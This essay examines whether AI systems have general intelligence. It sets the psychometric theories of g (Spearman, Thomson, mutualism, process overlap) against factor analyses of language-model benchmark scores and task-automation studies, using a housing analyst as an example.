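| They have no body. | People would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. |
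| They have no goals of their own. | An oracle that spoke only when someone asked it a question could still be intelligent. |
| They have no model of the world. | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. |
| They need far more examples than a child. | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. |
| They confidently state falsehoods. | People have false memories and cognitive biases too. |

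Some of the answers are stronger than others. The answer about chess works if the question is how well someone plays now. But an employer who needed the chess master to take up another game would care whether that took one year or ten, and this is the main question if general intelligence is defined by learning. Daniel Story, one of the commenters, pointed out that the definition itself refers to what humans can do. That makes it odd to dismiss the objection about bodies as biased towards humans, since some human cognitive tasks involve movement. On falsehoods, another commenter observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge is weak, while a language model's errors are unpredictable.

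Other critics object to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. The philosopher Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however good the trick, because we know what sort of methods conjurors use. Feser follows Searle in holding that AI systems respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, and says that more data can only make the simulation more convincing. Because this claim is about understanding, nothing a system did could count as evidence against it.

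In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of text, already explains what they do, so we needn't suppose they are intelligent. But if neuroscientists completely explained how neurons produce a person's speech, it wouldn't follow that the person isn't intelligent.

The strongest reply is that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but how much it shows depends on what else we know. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the central point in the comments on Daily Nous. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but would need to look harder if a lot of people were making imitation fruit. Similarly, we can reasonably infer more from a person's good answers than from a machine's, because we know the person has a human brain and isn't cheating.

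This applies especially to abilities that nobody has tested. When a person passes a hard exam, an employer can assume a good deal about what else that person can do, because people who have one of these abilities usually have the others. The same may not be true of a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes this point about IQ tests.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their classifications often matched. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident verdict anyway. An institute that compared only the classifications would miss this difference, which matters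 a lot when an analyst has to decide which studies to trust.

The reply weakens as people test AI systems directly on more kinds of work, which leaves less to infer. Some of the evidence behind it is also out of date. Marcus and his co-authors played down AI's proofs of open problems as mostly recombining existing techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure, which was not true of the Riemann hypothesis. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent.

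### What matters for replacing the analyst

The institute's report gets written whether or not the system understands what rent is, provided the report is equally good. Understanding may matter morally, because if the system has experiences, the institute might owe it some consideration. Some clients may also want to deal with a person. A tenants' association might refuse to discuss evictions with something that can't know what it is like to lose a home. The institute would then have to keep someone for those discussions, even if the system's reports had no faults.

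The process matters to the institute mainly because it helps predict what the system will do next. One system might judge studies by their methods, and another by how often analysts have cited the journal. Both could have picked the same studies for last year's report, but the second would underrate a good study in a new journal.

Brittleness most directly affects whether the institute can do without the analyst. If the system flags new rent figures that don't match the old ones, a colleague can deal with the occasional problem. If it combines them without warning, someone who knows nearly everything the analyst knew has to check every chart.

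## Why human mental abilities are correlated, and what that shows

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this tendency with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, and a negative correlation means that people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. In almost every set of mental tests that researchers have tried, all the correlations are positive. This finding, called the positive manifold, is the best-known evidence that intelligence is a single property.

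In his 1904 paper *General Intelligence*, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported testing how well the 24 oldest children of an English village school could tell apart shades of grey, weights and musical notes. He compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. At a preparatory school with 37 boys, he compared their standing in four school subjects with their musical ability and how well they could distinguish pitches. The measures all correlated with one another. Even pitch discrimination and classics (Latin and Greek) had a correlation of 0.66. Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists still disagree about whether it is one function or a group.

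### Extracting a general factor

A general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of what a set of test scores have in common. Four of Spearman's measures are enough to show how to calculate one:

| | Classics | French | English | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |

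Suppose that one factor is all these measures have in common. Each measure then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings. Nobody can observe the factor, but the loadings follow from the table:

1. Multiply the correlation of classics with French by its correlation with English, then divide by the correlation between French and English. The loadings of French and English cancel, which leaves the square of the loading of classics: 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.966.
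2. Take the square root. Classics has a loading of 0.983.
3. Divide the other correlations in the classics row by 0.983. French has a loading of 0.84, English 0.79 and music 0.64.

These steps did not use music's correlations with French and English, so those correlations can serve as a check. The loadings predict 0.84 × 0.64 = 0.54 for French and 0.79 × 0.64 = 0.51 for English, and Spearman observed 0.57 and 0.51. Mathematics, which the table leaves out, fits less well. The same method predicts that its correlation with French is 0.60, but Spearman found 0.67.

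Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance, or differences in scores, that the factor accounts for. Here the share is 97% for classics and 41% for music, and the average over the four is 68%. Researchers now use software that fits all the correlations at once, and they usually get a lower share. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a 2021 review, puts the typical share at 40–60%. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports that g accounted for 38.9% of the variance in four short tests among 76,783 participants in the UK Biobank health study.

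Different sets of tests also produce much the same g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies these methods to language models, cites research in which g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. When the Biobank researchers changed some of the tests, the new versions of g still correlated at 0.8 or higher with the original.

Larger data sets contradicted Spearman's first theory, that g explains all the correlations between reasonably different tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on g predict. Psychologists therefore added narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. These factors are also positively correlated, so one can extract a g from them, and most current models are hierarchies with g at the top.

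### Why a factor need not be a cause

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that finding a general factor adds little once we know the correlations are positive. If every correlation in a table is positive, it follows from algebra that some weighted sum of the scores correlates positively with all of them. Shalizi also extracted factors from data on cars. The leading one rose with price, weight, length and horsepower and fell with gas mileage, so it basically measured a car's size. Size is a useful summary of these measurements, but no single part of a car produces it.

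The factor often accounts for much of the variance, though algebra doesn't guarantee that it will. Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. One might therefore expect a share of 40–60% from a few fairly strong positive correlations, whatever produced them.

The correlations could have been zero, so they are a substantial fact about people and still need an explanation. A common cause is one explanation, but the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that there are others.

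### Thomson's sampling model

In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson (1951) set out a model he had been developing since 1916. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small elements, which he called bonds. He left open what they were, though he thought they had something to do with nerve cells. Each test draws on some of the bonds, and two tests are correlated because they draw on some of the same ones.

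In a simple version, there are N elements, and people differ on each one independently, so being strong on one is no guide to being strong on another. The elements all vary equally, and a person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths on the elements it uses. The first test uses a random fraction p₁ of the elements and the second a random fraction p₂. The correlation then follows in four steps:

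1. The first test uses p₁N elements and the second uses p₂N.
2. A fraction p₂ of the first test's elements will, on average, also be in the second test. The two therefore share about p₁p₂N elements.
3. Only the shared elements make the scores vary together. If each element has a variance of 1, the covariance of the two scores is p₁p₂N, and their variances are p₁N and p₂N.
4. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. This gives p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

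With 1,000 elements and fractions of 0.4 and 0.9, the tests use 400 and 900 elements and share about 360. The correlation is 360 / √(400 × 900) = 360 / 600 = 0.6, which is also the square root of 0.4 × 0.9.

One common factor would produce the same correlation if the tests had loadings of √0.4 and √0.9, or about 0.63 and 0.95. Adding more tests doesn't distinguish the two explanations. If a third test uses half the elements, its correlations with the first two are about 0.45 and 0.67. Someone who applied Spearman's method to the first test would calculate 0.6 × 0.45 / 0.67, or about 0.4, and report that g accounts for 40% of the variance. In Thomson's model, 0.4 is the fraction of the elements that the test uses.

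Some pairs of tests will overlap more or less than average, so the match is only approximate when there are few elements. Thomson worked through all the possibilities for minds with six elements and then with twelve, which took 1,078,110 cases, and found that the scatter around the one-factor pattern shrank by about half. With as many elements as a brain might contain, the scatter would almost disappear.

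Shalizi simulated 1,000 people taking 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance (the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%) and passed a standard statistical check for whether a single factor was enough. Scores from real intelligence tests fail that check, so the simplest version of the model doesn't fully explain them. Thomson thought the mind also has "sub-pools" of elements, such as verbal ones, which would produce the narrower factors. He also used sub-pools to answer Spearman's objection that a high correlation would require each test to use nearly the whole mind. Two similar tests might correlate highly because each uses most of the same sub-pool.

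Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, compared modern versions of the two models and concluded that they are statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

Thomson's model supports the claim that general intelligence is not one thing. It supports the assembly view less, because his elements, like Minsky's agents, are much smaller than the subtasks of a job, and different subtasks share them. A set of programs that each did one subtask would not have this structure, though it might still do the job.

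### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and become correlated because each helps the others develop. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets better at reasoning, which in turn helps the child work out the meanings of new words. Thomson's model explains the correlations by what the tests share, so tests that each measured only one separate ability would be uncorrelated, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out. Under mutualism, even those tests would be correlated, because the abilities have influenced each other.

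Suppose, for example, that each child has one limit for vocabulary and an unrelated limit for reasoning. Each ability grows until it equals its own limit plus a fifth of the other ability's level. A child whose limits are both 10 reaches 12.5 on both. A child with limits of 20 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning reaches about 22.9 and 14.6. The second child is better at reasoning than the first, although their reasoning limits are the same. Across a population in which both limits vary equally, the correlation between the abilities would be about 0.38, with no common cause. The influences can also be indirect, so not every ability has to affect every other directly.

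If mutualism is right, people who are better at one ability should later gain more in others, which can be tested only by measuring the same people more than once. Rogier Kievit and colleagues, in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017), studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than one in which g drove both. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

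None of these researchers changed one ability to see whether the other changed too, so something unmeasured, such as a good school, could have improved both. The statistical methods are also open to dispute. A study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren reported in 2026 that reasoning and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other, but *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* reanalyzed the data and found them inconclusive.

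### Processes that many tasks need

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, builds on Thomson's model. Thomson assumed that a test was equally likely to draw on any element. Kovacs and Conway think that tests draw on some processes much more often than others, especially the executive processes that people use to keep information in mind, ignore distractions and switch between steps. A verbal test and a spatial test both need these executive processes, even though the specialised processes they need might be quite different.

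The theory also treats general processes as bottlenecks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a person can make up for a weak specialised process with others in the same domain, but not for a weak general process with other general ones. For example, someone who struggles to remember the wording of a question might use its meaning instead, but someone who keeps losing track of the question will do badly on verbal, numerical and spatial tests, however good their specialised skills are.

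On this account, g results from the overlap and does not cause the scores. The theory still resembles the single-capacity view, because it includes processes that nearly all demanding mental work depends on, but it includes several of them instead of one. The practical consequence might be similar for someone trying to build a housing analyst from parts. A system with excellent programs for data, prose and citations would do badly at most of the job if it kept losing track of the question.

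### The case for a common cause

People who believe that g is a real cause can point out that mental tests that correlate negatively are very hard to find, as Thomson himself remarked. Even seemingly unrelated tests, such as choosing the missing piece of an abstract pattern and defining words, both load heavily on g. A person's g also helps predict their school results, job performance, income and lifespan. Shalizi objects that psychologists tend to accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, which makes the positive manifold partly their own creation. That can't explain Spearman's results, because he used school subjects and musical pitch before modern intelligence tests existed.

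Most of this evidence fits the rival accounts too. In Thomson's model, any two broad sets of tests would give similar versions of g, because both would measure roughly how strong a person was across the whole pool of elements. A combined score can also predict outcomes without being a cause of them. Shalizi imagines a score that combines intelligence, fitness and good looks. It might predict success in life better than an IQ score, but that wouldn't show that a single hidden quality produced all three.

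Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by criticising Thomson's model. Because each element can contribute to any test, Tredoux regards the elements as general intelligence divided into parts. The correlation √(p₁p₂) is just Spearman's product of two loadings, and to derive it Thomson had to assume that tests use different fractions of the elements. Tredoux adds that hard problems have steps that depend on each other, so independent elements can't solve them unless something organises the work, and Thomson never explained what would.

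Tredoux is right that the elements have to be reusable, and that Thomson had no theory of how a mind solves a problem. But if g consists of elements that vary independently, no single quantity makes a person good at everything, and losing some elements needn't affect the rest. The organising process is a better candidate for a single capacity. Critics of the assembly view say a list of subtasks leaves this process out, but the correlations are not evidence that it exists.

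### Evidence from outside the test scores

Brain damage can show whether one ability can be impaired without another. In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) studied 473 patients with damage to particular areas of the brain. They used a statistical model to separate g from language, memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability, then looked at which injuries were associated with low scores on each. Low g was associated mainly with damage on the left side, around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, and in the connections between regions. After they removed the influence of g, the damage maps for the specific abilities overlapped less, and many differed clearly from the map for g.

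Brain damage can harm one ability more than others, which is evidence against the idea that a single mechanism produces them all. Some injuries do lower scores on all kinds of tests, as we would expect if g had a physical basis. But an injury to connections that many separate processes use would have the same effect, so this result fits process overlap theory at least as well.

Training experiments are another way to separate the accounts. If practice could strengthen a single capacity, every ability that depended on it should improve. If tests share only some elements, practice should help most on similar tasks. Experiments with memory exercises have mostly found the second pattern, with clear gains on similar exercises and little or no lasting gain in reasoning. A single capacity could still exist if the exercises never strengthened it. The results also fit poorly with a strong form of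 mutualism, in which improving one ability should gradually improve the others, although a few weeks of practice in adulthood may be too short and too late in life to produce that effect.

Scores have also risen between generations, a trend called the Flynn effect. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) notes that the gains tend to be larger for solving unfamiliar problems than for using acquired knowledge. If only one capacity had risen, scores on each test should have risen roughly in line with how strongly that test correlates with it. Some researchers conclude that intelligence itself has not risen, while others conclude that better conditions have let people specialise.

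Genetic studies find that many genetic variants influence more than one mental ability. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) examined a genetic version of the general factor, g, which summarises the genetic influences that seven cognitive measures share. This factor was significantly associated with 15 of 20 other traits, such as health conditions. Five, including educational attainment, showed signs of more specific genetic links that the general factor did not capture.

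Genes that affect many abilities at once are better evidence for a common cause than the heritability of g. If Thomson's independent elements were each heritable, their sum would be too. Shalizi compares this to adding a person's height to the level of fat in their blood, which gives a heritable but meaningless number. Genes shared across abilities are common causes, but they need not act through one mental capacity. A gene might, for example, affect how nerve cells grow throughout the brain. Childhood illness and poor schooling can also hold back many abilities together.

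Even unrelated genes can become correlated. Thomson cites Bronson Price's 1936 argument that people who are good at one thing tend to marry people who are good at others. Their children are then more likely to inherit both advantages, even though neither ability helps the other and no gene affects both.

The evidence therefore favours some influences that affect a wide range of human abilities, along with many that affect only specific ones. The accounts can also all be true, since children might use the same processes for different tasks, have genes that affect many of those processes, and use each ability to develop the others.

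### Differences between people and the parts of a mind

Whatever causes it, g describes how people differ from each other. If a thousand exact copies of the housing analyst took the tests, they would all get the same score on each one. Calculating a correlation involves dividing by how much the scores vary, which here would be zero, so the correlations would be undefined and there would be no positive manifold and no g. Each copy would still be as intelligent as the analyst, able to plan a report, write it and notice that the definition of rent had changed.

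For the same reason, a large g doesn't show that a mind has only one working part. Cars differ mainly in size, but each needs an engine, wheels and brakes, and is of little use if any of them is missing. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019), a study of a widely used intelligence test, describes the claim that g is an ability inside each person as an interpretation of the statistics. Thomson thought it more than likely that different people do the same test in different ways, and that the same person does it differently at different times. If he was right, two analysts could have the same g score even though their minds divide up the work quite differently.

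## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at history and programming, scores on those benchmarks are positively correlated, and researchers can calculate a general factor from them. This factor describes how models differ from each other, as the general factor in humans describes how people differ.

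### From three factors to one

Early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues compared 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance, described the results best: comprehension, reasoning, and skill at predicting the next word of a text. Models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. But 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index where 0.95 or more counts as a good fit.

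Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied many more models. They took 3,862 from a public repository and kept 591 after removing slight variations of others. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common-sense reasoning was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. By their figures, the average correlation in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variance.

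A stronger factor doesn't necessarily mean that models have more general intelligence than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that models don't get tired or distracted and can answer hundreds of questions per test. Longer tests contain less random error, which makes their correlations higher. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather similar, and none measured spatial ability.

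In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a strong general factor. They analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions in people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated strongly (0.86) with their averages on standard benchmarks, but scores on one of the three tests, a set of abstract visual pattern puzzles, hardly correlated with the benchmark averages at all (0.09). The strength of a general factor therefore depends a good deal on which tests are included.

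In another of the three tests, participants look for tokens hidden in boxes and try not to open any box unnecessarily. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had already opened, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of what the picture already showed. A person and a model could therefore get the same score on this test for different reasons.

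### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer examined whether the general factor in AI has changed over time. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing, so the main results come from about 20 models and four or five benchmarks. Krakauer measures the factor by the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as one number can. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, its share rose and then fell:

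| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every company used the same method, training larger models on more data, so all the models' abilities improved together. Companies then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were especially good at difficult mathematics and science, but their lead was smaller on tests of recall.

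If this is right, the abilities of AI systems began to separate just as the systems became much more capable. But the last period has only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would typically give a first component with a share of around 60%, so 64% is very weak evidence. The earlier decline is better supported. With a fifth benchmark added, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which had seven models each. This decline may still partly reflect the benchmarks, because as leading models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together and the small remaining differences are more likely to be due to chance.

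Krakauer also subtracted the first component to see what was left. Of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks, seven became negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another. However, the average would have been about this low whether or not there were any trade-offs:

1. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average.
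2. What remains for each model therefore adds up to about zero. A model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others.
3. If the five sets of remaining scores each have a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 5 + 20r, where r is their average correlation.
4. The sum is always zero, so its variance is zero too, and r must be −5/20, or −0.25.

The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairings resemble the narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, that psychologists find beneath g in people.

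### Known reasons for the correlations

Psychologists still argue about why human abilities correlate. For AI systems, several causes are known, and they would produce a general factor even if the abilities had little to do with each other.

One reason scores on different benchmarks correlate is that newer models are better at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, a model's release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance on each benchmark. Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged four to sixteen and ignored their ages, vocabulary would correlate with height. Krakauer allowed for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. On five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the correlation.

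Size is another reason that models' abilities rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle. The average correlation between scores on different kinds of puzzle fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for each model's number of parameters, the values that it learns in training. A standard factor analysis found five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. The number of parameters explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is best understood as a stand-in for size.

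The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Kearns's preferred analysis added size to the statistical model and rescaled the scores, assuming that they follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. The dominant factor then split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But when Kearns rescaled the scores and left size out, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Size clearly matters, but a substantial correlation remains after accounting for it.

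Even if model size fully explained why test scores rise together, models need not have a single underlying capacity. A larger model might do better on every test because it can store more facts and more separate skills. Thomson's model, in which tests draw on overlapping sets of small elements, also predicts that scores would rise together.

Shared training data has a similar effect. Companies train their models on much the same text from the internet. A company that assembles a larger or cleaner collection gets more or better text on mathematics, history and computer code at once, so its model may improve at all three even if they have nothing else in common.

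Finally, developers work to raise scores on the benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at, whereas nobody designs people to do well on intelligence tests. A company with more money and better engineers can work on every popular benchmark at once, so the general factor partly measures how much effort went into a model.

The factor studies do little to settle the dispute between the assembly view and the single-capacity view, because models would show positive correlations whether one capacity produced all their skills or developers had taught them each skill separately. A better test would be to train a model on one kind of task and measure how much it improved at the others.

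### A score for ten abilities

Correlations also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, because scores that are all zero don't vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead checks each model against a list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used hierarchical model of human intelligence. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and well developed as those of a well-educated adult. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

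| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the other three did not change. Neither model could store long-term memories to any appreciable degree. The tests for this ability include recalling the plot of a film seen last weekend and following a formatting rule given earlier in the week. A study that looked only at correlations between these two models would not have detected this weakness.

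These 2025 scores predate GPT-6 Astra, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on them. They are more useful as an example of how uneven a model's abilities can be than as a guide to what the latest models can't do.

The definition treats general intelligence as a collection of abilities, but it doesn't count jobs or subtasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict automation. The definition leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that breadth here means covering all ten areas, not coping with new conditions. A system could therefore score high enough to meet this definition without meeting one based on learning.

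### What an average can hide

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so points for one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories. Its speed adds nine points to the total, but Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions should count as generally intelligent.

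A geometric mean treats gaps differently. With ten abilities, one multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The systems below are made up:

| Scores on the ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 81% on all ten | 81% | 81% |
| 90% on nine, 10% on one | 82% | 72% |
| 90% on nine, 1% on one | 81% | 57% |
| 90% on nine, 0% on one | 81% | 0% |

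The first system, which is fairly good at everything, has the same arithmetic mean as the last, which lacks an ability altogether, but their geometric means are clearly different. GPT-5's score falls from 57% to zero when it is calculated as a geometric mean.

But the geometric mean can exaggerate small improvements. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for storing memories instead of zero, its geometric mean would have risen from zero to 39%, making a barely working memory look like a breakthrough. A score of 10% would have raised it to 49%. The geometric mean also treats every ability as essential. A housing analyst who can't hear can still write excellent reports, but one who learns in week three that the definition of rent has changed and forgets by week five will publish a misleading chart. Which average is more appropriate depends on the work and on whether anything else can make up for the missing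 ability.

Software can sometimes supply an ability that a model lacks. An institute could give the model a file for recording what it learns about each dataset, and have it read the file before every new step. Reynolds describes such methods as faking persistence, a reasonable criticism if the question is what the model itself can do. On the assembly view, though, adding such parts is how one would expect to reach human level, so the score that matters would be that of the model and its files together. The file would still have to contain the right notes, and the model would have to recognise when one was relevant.

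### Crashing waves and rising tides

AI systems' abilities could improve together or separately, as could their performance on different work tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two patterns of improvement. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, success rates improve more gradually across a wide range of tasks. The team, from MIT's FutureTech group, published its first results in March 2026, based on over 3,000 tasks and more than 17,000 evaluations by workers. A July update expanded this to 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations.

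The tasks came from the O*NET database of occupations. The researchers kept those that involved text and that a language model seemed likely to make at least 10% shorter. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, as a manager would. A rating of 7 meant the answer was good enough to use without editing.

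In the July results, 60% of answers reached that standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The rate varied by type of work, from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. The success rate fell only from about 60% to 53% for tasks that would take a person ten times as long. METR had found a much steeper decline on software and research tasks, equivalent to a fall from 60% to about 34%.

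Newer models also outperformed older ones by a similar amount on short and long tasks, and across most types of work. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues interpret these results as a "rising tide" of broad improvement, and calculate that if this continues, success rates on most of these tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030.

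The two patterns have different consequences for automating a role piece by piece. Suppose AI succeeds at the analyst's ten subtasks 60% of the time on average. After a series of crashing waves, it might do six of them reliably and fail at the other four. The institute could automate those six and leave the analyst with the rest. With a rising tide, it might get each of the ten right 60% of the time. About four would need fixing in each report, but not the same four each time, so the analyst would have to check all ten.

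In the second case, no subtask can be handed over completely, even though the average is the same. The institute would get faster drafts, and the analyst would keep the whole role for longer. As success rates approached 100%, many subtasks might become safe to hand over at around the same time. Mertens and colleagues expect a rising tide to give workers and governments more warning, which seems right if they watch the success rates. If they watched only which subtasks no longer needed a person, they might see little change for years and then a lot.

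However, the results are less clear about individual tasks than the metaphor suggests. They show that a task's length poorly predicts whether a model will succeed. If models mastered each task abruptly, but at dates unrelated to its length, the average success rate would still rise smoothly, and models would still do nearly as well on long tasks as on short ones. Only five models attempted each example, which is too few to track progress on a single task and rule this out. The analyst might therefore still find that AI does some subtasks reliably and can barely do others.

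A rising tide also fits the way developers now improve AI. When they release a new general model, it does better at drafting, data analysis and checking at once, without anyone having built a separate program for each. This counts against a version of the assembly view in which engineers complete one narrow part after another, but it is compatible with one in which the same model fills many roles, as in Drexler's later proposals.

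Each task the workers judged had a prompt containing all the information the model needed, and the model had to answer in no more than 700 words without opening files or talking to anyone. The study therefore tested whether AI can do a subtask once someone has separated it from the rest of the job. To check a chart in the housing report, a model would need to know where the figures came from, which definition of rent they used and why the analyst had chosen them. Someone at the institute would have to put all of that into the prompt.

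## Whether thinking can be divided into small steps and put back together

Companies built today's leading AI systems by training single models on very broad data, rather than by building a separate program for each subtask. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before release, one underlying model helped engineers with large software migrations, designed three working electronic devices, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The same model also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

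Developers now give such models tools, and often have many copies of a model work on one project, with each copy seeing only part of it. The housing institute could give each of the analyst's ten subtasks to a copy of the same model. It would then want to know whether the results fitted together as well as if one analyst had done everything, rather than whether ten separately built programs could do the subtasks.

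### Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions

In their debate, Hanson expected AI to grow out of a lot of accumulated content, while Yudkowsky expected it to come from a few deep insights. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* revisited the debate about fifteen years after it began. For each prediction, it compared how surprising the outcome would have been to someone who held each view.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
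|---|---|---|---|
| Was entering knowledge by hand, as in Cyc, a promising approach? | no | yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI projects easily share what their systems had learned? | no | yes | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one project help others? | not much | yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | yes | no | Hanson |
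| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | not much | yes | too unclear to call |

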